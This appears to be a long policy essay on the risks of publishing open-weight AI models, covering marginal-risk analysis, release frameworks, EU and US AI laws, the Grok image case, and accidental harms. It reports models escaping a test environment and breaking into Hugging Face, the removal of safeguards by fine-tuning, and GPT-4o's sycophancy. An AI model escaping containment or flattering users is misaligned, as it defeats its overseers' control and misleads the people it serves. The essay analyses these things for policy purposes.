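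The argument about power applies only to weights close to the frontier, since a model years out of date is no counterweight to anyone. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reports that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies the government excludes can still use open weights. Eiras and colleagues go further in their longer paper, arguing that if one company or government alone controlled an AI system with very general abilities, nobody else could oversee it effectively. With open models, regulators could use AI to keep companies in check, and consumers could use it to protect themselves.

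This benefit is hard to compare with the risks, because nobody can count the abuses of power that openness has prevented. It is also limited. Few organisations own enough computers to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models do much to reduce the concentration of power among chip and computing suppliers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists only Chinese models as capable open models: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. People who build on these models depend less on American companies, but they rely on a few Chinese companies for the next version.

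Releasing older weights or granting private access would preserve most of the value for research and testing. The case for publishing the most capable models therefore rests mainly on private defence and the balance of power, and those benefits have to outweigh any risk that publication adds.

### Measuring the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step test for estimating this marginal risk. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six studies couldn't show that open models had made anything more dangerous, though the gaps didn't make them wrong.

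Spear-phishing is one example of how the test works. In this kind of fraud, a criminal sends a message tailored to one person, such as an email to an accounts clerk that seems to come from the clerk's boss. For spear-phishing today, the steps might go as follows.

1. Identify the threat. A small criminal group uses a downloaded model to write thousands of tailored emails asking staff to pay false invoices.
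2. Describe the risk without open models. Criminals sent emails like these long before generative AI, and they can also get hosted models to write them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email filters catch many fraudulent messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. Many firms also require a second person to approve large payments.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A false request for payment reads much like an honest one, so a hosted model's guardrails will miss many of them. Keeping weights private would therefore prevent few of these emails, although a company could still ban an account that asked for thousands.
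5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Filters can use AI as well, and the clerk can phone the boss to check, whichever model wrote the email.
6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumes that filters keep up and that the fraud arrives in writing. A call in a cloned voice doesn't pass through an email filter, so it needs an analysis of its own.

The added risk looks small, particularly since people can already download many models that write well. Losses from phishing may still be enormous, but withholding the next model would do little to reduce them. Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing, one of the seven, covered neither existing defences nor evidence of added risk, the two steps that matter most to this result.

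Kapoor and colleagues applied the test themselves to two other kinds of misuse. They found a considerable added risk for sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and many image models run on a phone or laptop. They found little added risk for automated searches for software flaws. That conclusion was reasonable in February 2024, but the answers to several of the test's steps have since changed.

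| Step | Searching for software flaws, 2024 | Hacking, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and states find flaws automatically | They can also leave much of the attack to a model |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Attackers also misuse hosted models, sometimes with stolen keys |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, scanning one's own software | The same, plus stronger guardrails on some hosted models |
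| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers using open models for this | An open model has completed simulated attacks, but most reports of real attacks don't name the model |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same tools and know their own systems better | Still true, but fixes can take months to reach everyone |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them, and attackers gain no sharp advantage | Many small organisations lack the best tools, and models' hacking ability has jumped |

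The right-hand column covers a wider range of hacking because models can now do more. Kapoor and colleagues warn against lumping different kinds of attack together, so a full analysis would separate finding flaws, writing malware and running a whole attack.

The answer for 2026 also depends on what we compare a release with. Publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights added considerable risk compared with keeping it as a hosted service, because Moonshot can no longer ban attackers or withdraw the model. But the release added little to the existing risk, because people could already download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored slightly higher on Moonshot's hacking test.

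Kapoor and colleagues allow both kinds of comparison, so a developer can truthfully report whichever gives the lower number. They also acknowledge that their test can't settle whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

A developer that weighs the risks and benefits of release should at least use the same comparison for both, rather than measuring the risks against existing open models and the benefits against a world without any. If an equally good model is already available, another release adds little danger, but it also gives researchers and defenders little they didn't have.

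### Three replies from 2024

Eiras and colleagues thought critics exaggerated the dangers of open models. Three of their replies are still common in the debate, but some have held up better than others.

They replied first that people can break closed models too. Eiras and colleagues accepted that several studies had found closed models safer, but they expected the gap to narrow. The reply still holds for weakly protected hosted models such as Grok 4.5, but it is much weaker for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that those two held up in FAR.AI's tests, whereas the open model Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any pushback. On this evidence, the gap between the best-protected hosted models and open ones is now very large.

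Another reply was that closed models leak. An early customer leaked a model made by the French company Mistral, and some developers install closed models on customers' machines, where the developers may be unable to withdraw them. A leading model could also leak in 2026, and a stolen copy would be as hard to recall as a published one. But the possibility of a leak is a reason to guard the weights better rather than publish them. The attackers who used Claude through stolen keys did not have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it noticed.

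The third reply was that a lack of information rarely stops an attacker. In their longer paper, Eiras and colleagues argued that someone who wants to build a weapon mostly lacks materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model can't supply. This is still partly right for biological weapons, since few novices succeeded in the Active Site trial, although newer models can give better advice than the ones those novices used.

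The reply no longer works for hacking. An AI agent provides labour as well as information, and the attacker doesn't need any rare materials. Eiras and colleagues rated existing defences against cyberattacks as "excellent" and saw no evidence that AI could discover zero-day flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. AI models now find many such flaws. The researchers did say that progress in AI might change their conclusions about both hacking and biology.

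Their shorter paper also limited its argument to the period before AI's abilities improve radically. Models that can attack a whole network by themselves may already be past that point. The longer paper supports openness even after that point, partly because more people could work on making AI systems do what their developers intend and could warn of failures early.

### What the US government decided

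The US Commerce Department considered the same evidence in a July 2024 report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models, which President Biden had ordered. It advised against restricting the models for the time being because it thought the evidence of added risk was too thin to justify limits. It wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it.

People still cite this decision in support of open release, but it was a judgement about the models of 2024. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as the Centre for Future Generations notes.

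US policy now treats open models more leniently than closed ones. An executive order from June 2026 lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing them. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the government wants to test only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and developers submit them voluntarily. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models. Xinhua adds that the government might still review an open model later if it shows breakthrough abilities.

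Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Conner (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

Exempting open models from government testing seems backwards, because nobody can withdraw them after release, while developers could still withdraw the closed models that the government tests. The exemption makes some sense if American open models are well behind the closed ones that officials have already tested. But the strongest open models are Chinese, so the review doesn't cover them either.

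None of this commits the government to open models. In August it left them off its list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models, partly because they reduce the cost of using AI (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

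### When every release looks small

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. The Centre for Future Generations calls this standard "a moving target". Each new model joins the existing models that developers compare the next one with. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

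Suppose developers accept any release that raises expected harm by no more than 5% over the level that existing open models have already produced. If each release adds exactly 5%, all of them pass. After ten releases, expected harm is about 1.6 times its original level (1.05¹⁰), and after twenty it is about 2.7 times. If developers instead compared every release with the original level and allowed a total increase of 25%, the fifth release would fail, because 1.05⁵ is about 1.28.

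A fixed starting point is better, but it should be a level of harm rather than a score on an ability test. If hospitals and power companies fix their software, a model with a given hacking score can do less damage and may become safe to publish.

Somebody also has to keep track of the total risk. Developers can't easily do this alone, because they don't know what their competitors are about to publish. Two companies with equally capable unpublished models could each argue that the other will probably release first, even though the first release will add nearly all of the risk.

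### Rules for deciding

In staged release, a developer widens access in steps and looks for problems before each one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

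Releasing a model in stages lets the developer fix problems it finds early and gives defenders some time to prepare. But the last step, publishing the weights, is as irreversible as publishing everything on the first day. Staging therefore reduces the lasting risk only if the developer is willing to stop before that step, or if defenders use the time well.

#### The tiered approach

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes tiers of access based on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain fully open. For a very capable model with clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, similar to how medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to their data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment for experimenting without downloading the weights. The most capable models might never become open.

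Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The think tank would prefer a formal international standard, but it thinks the usual process is too slow for AI.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the middle tier's limits on who can download a model are hard to enforce, citing Meta's attempt to restrict access to its first LLaMA model in 2023. A single dishonest or careless researcher can make the weights public. For dangerous models, sandboxes are therefore much safer than restricted downloads.

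#### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The most detailed proposal came out in November 2026. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it together with Z.AI, so a company that publishes some of the strongest open models helped to draft the rules. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people will use the model, and who can oversee them.
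- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability: what the model makes possible. For an open model, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, threats and capability together exceed what society can absorb. Developers judge this as a whole, without a formula. They then put the model in a green zone (publish the weights), a yellow zone (restrict or stage the release) or a red zone (suspend the release).

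Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A single professional team can remove an open model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download, so the number of skilled attackers doesn't limit the danger.

Considering resilience is better than asking only what a model can do, because the same hacking model might be unacceptable today and acceptable in a year, once organisations have fixed the flaws it can find. But Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", and published weights reach every society at once, including the least prepared. They also give no numbers, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

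The framework only partly solves the problem of a baseline that shifts as closed models improve. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases add up, and they want developers to review their thresholds periodically. They also treat models that cross certain red lines as unacceptable, whatever else is available. But they recommend testing a model according to how it compares with the best closed models, with only light checks for those well below that level. As closed models improve, a model with the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro will eventually need only light checks, even if it is no less dangerous.

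#### If one developer refuses

| Proposal | Who would apply it | If one developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | It can publish the weights immediately |
| Tiered release | Safety institutes set thresholds, and developers follow them | It can ignore the thresholds unless governments make them binding |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models and some checks by hosting platforms | Platforms can decline to host the weights, but copies can spread elsewhere |

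All three proposals are voluntary so far. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Around the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 model that, according to the Centre for Future Generations, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. This shows that one company's caution does little to restrain another, though it doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

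A single developer can still give defenders more time by withholding a model's weights. If its nearest open competitor is four months behind, defenders gain up to four months. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding another achieves almost nothing. So restraint matters most at the company with the most capable open model, which is also the company that can't claim its release adds nothing new.

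Governments could try to compel the others. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether governments could implement a ban on open-weight models.

Hedlin would rather the United States compete by making safer open-weight models a national priority. Good American models might win over businesses that now use Chinese ones, which would reduce accidents. However, someone planning an attack would have no reason to switch to the safer model.

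## What do AI laws require, and what have they changed?

Unlike voluntary frameworks, laws are binding on the developers they cover. The critics' second premise is that laws come late, cover only part of the problem and apply only within national borders.

Harm from AI often involves several parties. A company trains a model, somebody misuses it, and sometimes a platform such as a social network spreads the result. Legislators have written different laws for each.

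| Who the law binds | What it can change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | How well they test and guard a model | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Platforms | How far harmful content spreads and how long it stays up | Harm that needs no audience, such as a break-in |
| Users | Whether people attempt the harm at all | Offenders whom the police can't identify or arrest |

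Duties on developers reduce expected harm mainly by lowering the chance that an attempt succeeds, duties on platforms by limiting how severe the harm is, and criminal offences by lowering the number of attempts.

### Duties on developers

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest set of duties. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to its *General FAQ*, it normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations) and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers of any such model must document it, inform businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, but these duties do little to prevent misuse.

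Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is as capable as the most advanced ones. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but the Commission decides.

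The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the text of these duties. Developers must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect both the model and the computers that hold it.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, exempts models under a free and open-source licence from most of the paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. The strongest open-weight models therefore formally have the same duties as closed ones. These duties also apply to foreign developers, because the Commission counts offering a download in Europe as placing a model on the European market.

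Most people who modify a model have none of a developer's duties under this part of the Act. The Commission treats someone who fine-tunes a model as its developer only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a safeguard takes far less. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05% as much text as the original training, which is about 1/600 of the limit if computing rises in proportion to text. Someone who removes the guardrails from an open model and republishes it therefore has none of these duties.

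California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB-53) applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was later amended and now closely follows California's law.

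| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce risks, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model | Much the same as California |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
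| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Exemption for open weights | None | None | None |

The EU can fine a developer with annual sales of $20 billion up to $600 million, while California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. A company that size would worry more about the publicity than about a $1 million fine. The EU gives developers until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

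The three laws require developers to assess risks and act on them, but none sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A developer can therefore comply and still leave more risk than many people would tolerate.

#### Is computing power a sensible trigger?

Wang and Barocas (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that rules for generative models as a group end up broad but shallow. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and debug code. These uses share no single danger, so legislators rely on features the models share, such as the amount of computing used to train them, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. Wang and Barocas would rather regulate particular uses and look for safeguards at every step leading to a harm.

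By contrast, *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, argues that regulating the technology itself is particularly important because nobody knows how far general-purpose models will reach.

Which approach is better depends on the harm. Employment law can deal with a hiring tool that discriminates, whatever model it runs on. But when a model can help someone make a pathogen, the harmful use is already a serious crime, and regulators would be too late if they waited for it, so it makes sense to test the model first. In these laws the computing threshold only determines who must do the testing, and a crude measure may be good enough for that.

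The revenue test is harder to defend. A company that gives its best model away may earn less than $500 million, and California then does not require it to publish a framework, however capable the model is.

### American federal law

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements and existing powers. Its review of new models before release is voluntary and excludes American open-weight models. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them. An executive order can't override state laws by itself, because that requires an act of Congress or a valid federal rule. For now, developers have to plan for state laws and for the possibility that they will be overridden.

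The government moved much faster in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. Martin notes that the order also barred foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos.

The export controls changed access to a leading model faster than any other legal measure described here. They were also poorly targeted, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Export controls can cut off access to a hosted American model within days, but by December anyone could download a Chinese model that hacked about as well as Mythos 5.

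Officials can also change what AI companies do without issuing an order. On 8 December, Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Martin reports that the announcement followed accounts of the National Security Agency pressing AI companies to curb such research. Such requests are fast and flexible, but the public can't see their terms and companies can't appeal against them.

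*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a pause to let safety research catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Their statements have no legal force. A Commission spokesperson, asked about Amodei's proposal, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

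### China and Britain

China regulates AI services inside the country more tightly than the United States does. Since September 2025, companies there have had to put a visible label on AI-made content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. The rules don't cover someone in Europe who downloads a Chinese model and runs it at home.

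China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports, so the controls may do little to slow the publication of Chinese model weights. The government apparently wants to keep some techniques in China without ending open release.

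Britain had chosen not to pass a dedicated AI law when *Regulating Under Uncertainty* appeared in 2024. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated in late 2026 that international principles should come first, and Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Principles that many countries accept could deal with problems that cross borders better than a British law could. But they will take time, and countries can sign them without enforcing them.

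### What developers have done to comply

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the document showed how its practices matched new legal requirements, including those of California and the EU. The document is good evidence of what the laws have changed, because it can be compared with the voluntary safety policy OpenAI already had, the *Preparedness Framework*.

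Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI tests each model before deployment for signs that it has reached a new risk tier. If OpenAI can't rule this out, it may treat the model as if it has reached that tier. It then judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable and records its reasons, including what could make the judgement wrong. If that risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards.

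Much of this resembles the older policy, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach. But the new framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, but the EU's code of practice lists manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. The law seems to have led OpenAI to address the subject again. Its coverage is limited so far, since OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

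The framework also measures biological and chemical weapons risk against a fixed baseline. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. The release of other powerful models therefore can't make a new one look safer, as it could if each release were compared with the last.

OpenAI's framework does not give a number for acceptable risk. California's law gives the company a reason to leave one out, because the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. Transparency laws may therefore produce more documents but fewer firm commitments, unless regulators also judge whether the commitments are good enough.

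The duty to report incidents has a mixed record, and regulators that depend on companies to report their own failures will miss some of them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI told European regulators about a July incident in which its models got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. According to Soares, OpenAI didn't file a required report about an incident in May.

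### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The July incident and a similar one at Anthropic led to the first real test of the Commission's powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its questions covered security, outside testing and how the companies monitor the use of their models. One was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

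Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg as reporting that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. Officially, it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. Even a case opened in December would come about five months after the Hugging Face break-in, and by then open-weight models with similar hacking abilities may be available to download.

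#### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has a case. The Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models, which it defines to exclude models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both incidents happened during tests. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. If that model was never placed on the market, the duties to assess its risks may never have applied.

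The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Some of the text supports this. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development as well as its release, which would be odd if the duties began only at release. The Commission's guidance also treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a service it provides to others. A model that helps build or run a commercial chatbot could qualify.

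The Commission's reading is stronger for an early version of a model that a company later sells than for an experimental model used only for research. Stanciuc reports that one way round the problem may be to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But the Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, which could take years.

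Even a clear win might not help much with accidents in testing. The AI Office can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but those powers apply to models on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can reply that it has shut the model down and is using another one. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out what they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

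The Commission also has limited staff. Agence Europe reported before the new powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They supervise companies that employ thousands of people and hold nearly all the relevant evidence. New procedural rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, should help. Since 10 August, they have set out how companies must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts to examine it.

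### Platforms, users and synthetic images

Laws on platforms and users work best against AI-made sexual images, because the harm often depends on people sharing them. Several of these laws are older than today's image generators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher.

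In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty covers images made with any model, including open-weight models.

Delay limits how much removal helps. If an image would get 10,000 views in total, half of them in the first two days, a platform that takes the full 48 hours to remove it prevents at most 5,000 views, and fewer if the victim takes a week to discover the image. Removal also doesn't affect copies in private messages.

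#### The Grok case

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit pictures with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Many asked it to show real women in bikinis or wearing less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

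| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
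| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| 6 February | Creating intimate images of adults without consent becomes an offence in England and Wales |
| 29 June | The EU adopts a ban on AI systems that make such images |
| 2 December | The ban takes effect |

X made its main change about three weeks after the surge began and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. No regulator had fined X over the images by then. The threat of a fine probably mattered, but so did two national blocks and a lot of bad publicity, and nobody can say which persuaded the company. An earlier change had done little except charge for access. Even after the main change, Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from Grok in some of their tests.

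The case is evidence that law doesn't always arrive too late. Ofcom and the Commission could act within weeks because Parliament and the EU had passed platform laws years earlier, though not with this chatbot in mind. Those laws applied because Grok was built into a social network. But Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate images people made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every kind of chatbot.

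But three weeks was too slow to prevent three million images. The company could have tested the feature for this obvious misuse before launching it, but few laws at the time clearly required it to.

#### The EU's ban

The new European ban tries to fix that. Jarovsky (2026) quotes its terms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented, and all child sexual abuse material. A company may not offer an AI system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer a general image tool that lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent such material, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the tool without significant technical modification.

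Companies can no longer defend themselves by arguing that users broke the rules. They have to plan for foreseeable misuse and correct it when people report it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. A small company can easily run an app that undresses people in photographs, and if its turnover is €1 million, its maximum fine is €70,000. That may be less than the app earns, so the power to force the app off the market matters more than the fine.

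The ban's effect on open-weight image models is uncertain. The ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model on its own as only one component of a system. Courts will also have to decide what counts as "significant technical modification". If light fine-tuning counts as significant, the original model's developer is probably safe. If it doesn't, publishing an image model that people can easily adapt for abuse becomes legally risky in Europe. Offering Europeans an app built on a variant made for abuse is illegal either way.

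AI companies must also mark their systems' output as artificial in a form that software can read. Companies with older systems had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky points out that the marks have to be robust only as far as technically feasible. The marks will help platforms label ordinary AI pictures, but people who run an image model themselves can often leave them out, and a labelled picture still harms its victim.

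The AI Act doesn't apply to purely personal use, so dealing with users who make these images for themselves is mostly left to criminal law. Britain now punishes making the images as well as sharing them. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such images when this is likely to cause serious harm.

The same package of amendments that introduced the ban also postponed other parts of the AI Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring, education and policing, were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. This delay to a law that had already passed is a good example for critics who call AI law slow.

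### Can law reach downloaded copies and foreign developers?

A recall order can't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and a developer that publishes weights from abroad, with no staff, customers or money in Europe, can ignore a European fine.

Even if law can't reach a model file that anyone can download, it can reach the people and businesses around it, including the hosting companies that most people need to run the largest models. Sites that share models can take down variants made for abuse, platforms can remove the resulting images, and police can arrest offenders whichever model they used. Foreign developers often have something to lose too. Moonshot, for example, sells access to a hosted version of its model as well as publishing the weights, and it would lose customers if the EU restricted that service.

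This reply is strongest for sexual images, since they usually reach their audience through a platform, victims can report what they find, and many offenders live in the same country as their victims. The law can reduce how many people see these images and make the consequences of being caught more serious, but it doesn't stop a person from making them privately with a small model on a phone.

Regulation is much weaker against hacking. Breaking into computers has been illegal for decades, and some of the groups behind the largest AI-assisted attacks appear to have links to the Chinese and Russian states, which are unlikely to hand them over. Attackers also don't need to go through a platform to reach their victims. Hosting companies are the most promising target for regulators, but attackers can rent machines in a country with looser rules, and smaller models will probably need less hardware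 to do the same work in future.

Punishment after a biological attack would come too late, and someone willing to start an epidemic may not fear prison. Duties on developers matter most for this risk because they apply before a model is released.

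## Do guardrails and laws prevent accidental harm?

Bans and criminal penalties work only against offenders, but generative AI harms many people when there is no offender. A patient who asks about a medicine and a programmer who gives an agent a routine job aren't trying to get past a guardrail. If they are harmed, it is because the system made a mistake or they trusted it too much.

In some ways accidents are easier to prevent than misuse. Attackers search for the cases a guardrail misses, while ordinary users run into them only by chance, so testing a model on typical conversations gives a fair idea of how often accidents will happen. Ordinary users also have little reason to undo a fix or look for a model without guardrails.

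Guardrails against misuse do little to prevent accidents. An accident can start with a harmless request, which a filter for dangerous requests isn't designed to catch. The model may then give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, so neither the user nor the company notices it.

Wider use also creates far more opportunities for accidents. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). With 80% more users, cutting the failure rate by 65% would reduce the number of failures by only 37% (1.8 × 0.35 = 0.63), if each person used ChatGPT as much as before.

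### False statements in law and medicine

A language model learns to produce likely text, and an invented court case can look as likely as a real one. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after their side filed citations that ChatGPT had made up. The judge said there would be fewer such cases if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers. These errors are at least easy to catch, because anyone can look up whether a case exists, and opposing lawyers have a reason to check.

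Patients usually have nobody to check a chatbot's advice for them. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a woman who reduced her dose to zero and later died. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Both accounts are allegations, and to decide whether ChatGPT caused the harm, a court would also have to consider what each person would have done without it.

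Error rates are better documented in law. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from two leading legal publishers. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers tested products from 2024, and models have improved since. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error when both could search the web. That comparison covers all kinds of questions, so it doesn't measure the error rate for medical advice.

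Fewer errors don't necessarily mean less harm, because people may check a more reliable model less often. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is wrong in 20% of its answers and users check 80% of them. They then rely on a wrong answer 4% of the time. If the error rate falls to 5% but users check only 20% of answers, they still do so 4% of the time. A developer therefore can't measure this risk by testing the model alone.

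### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A model can also do harm through sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

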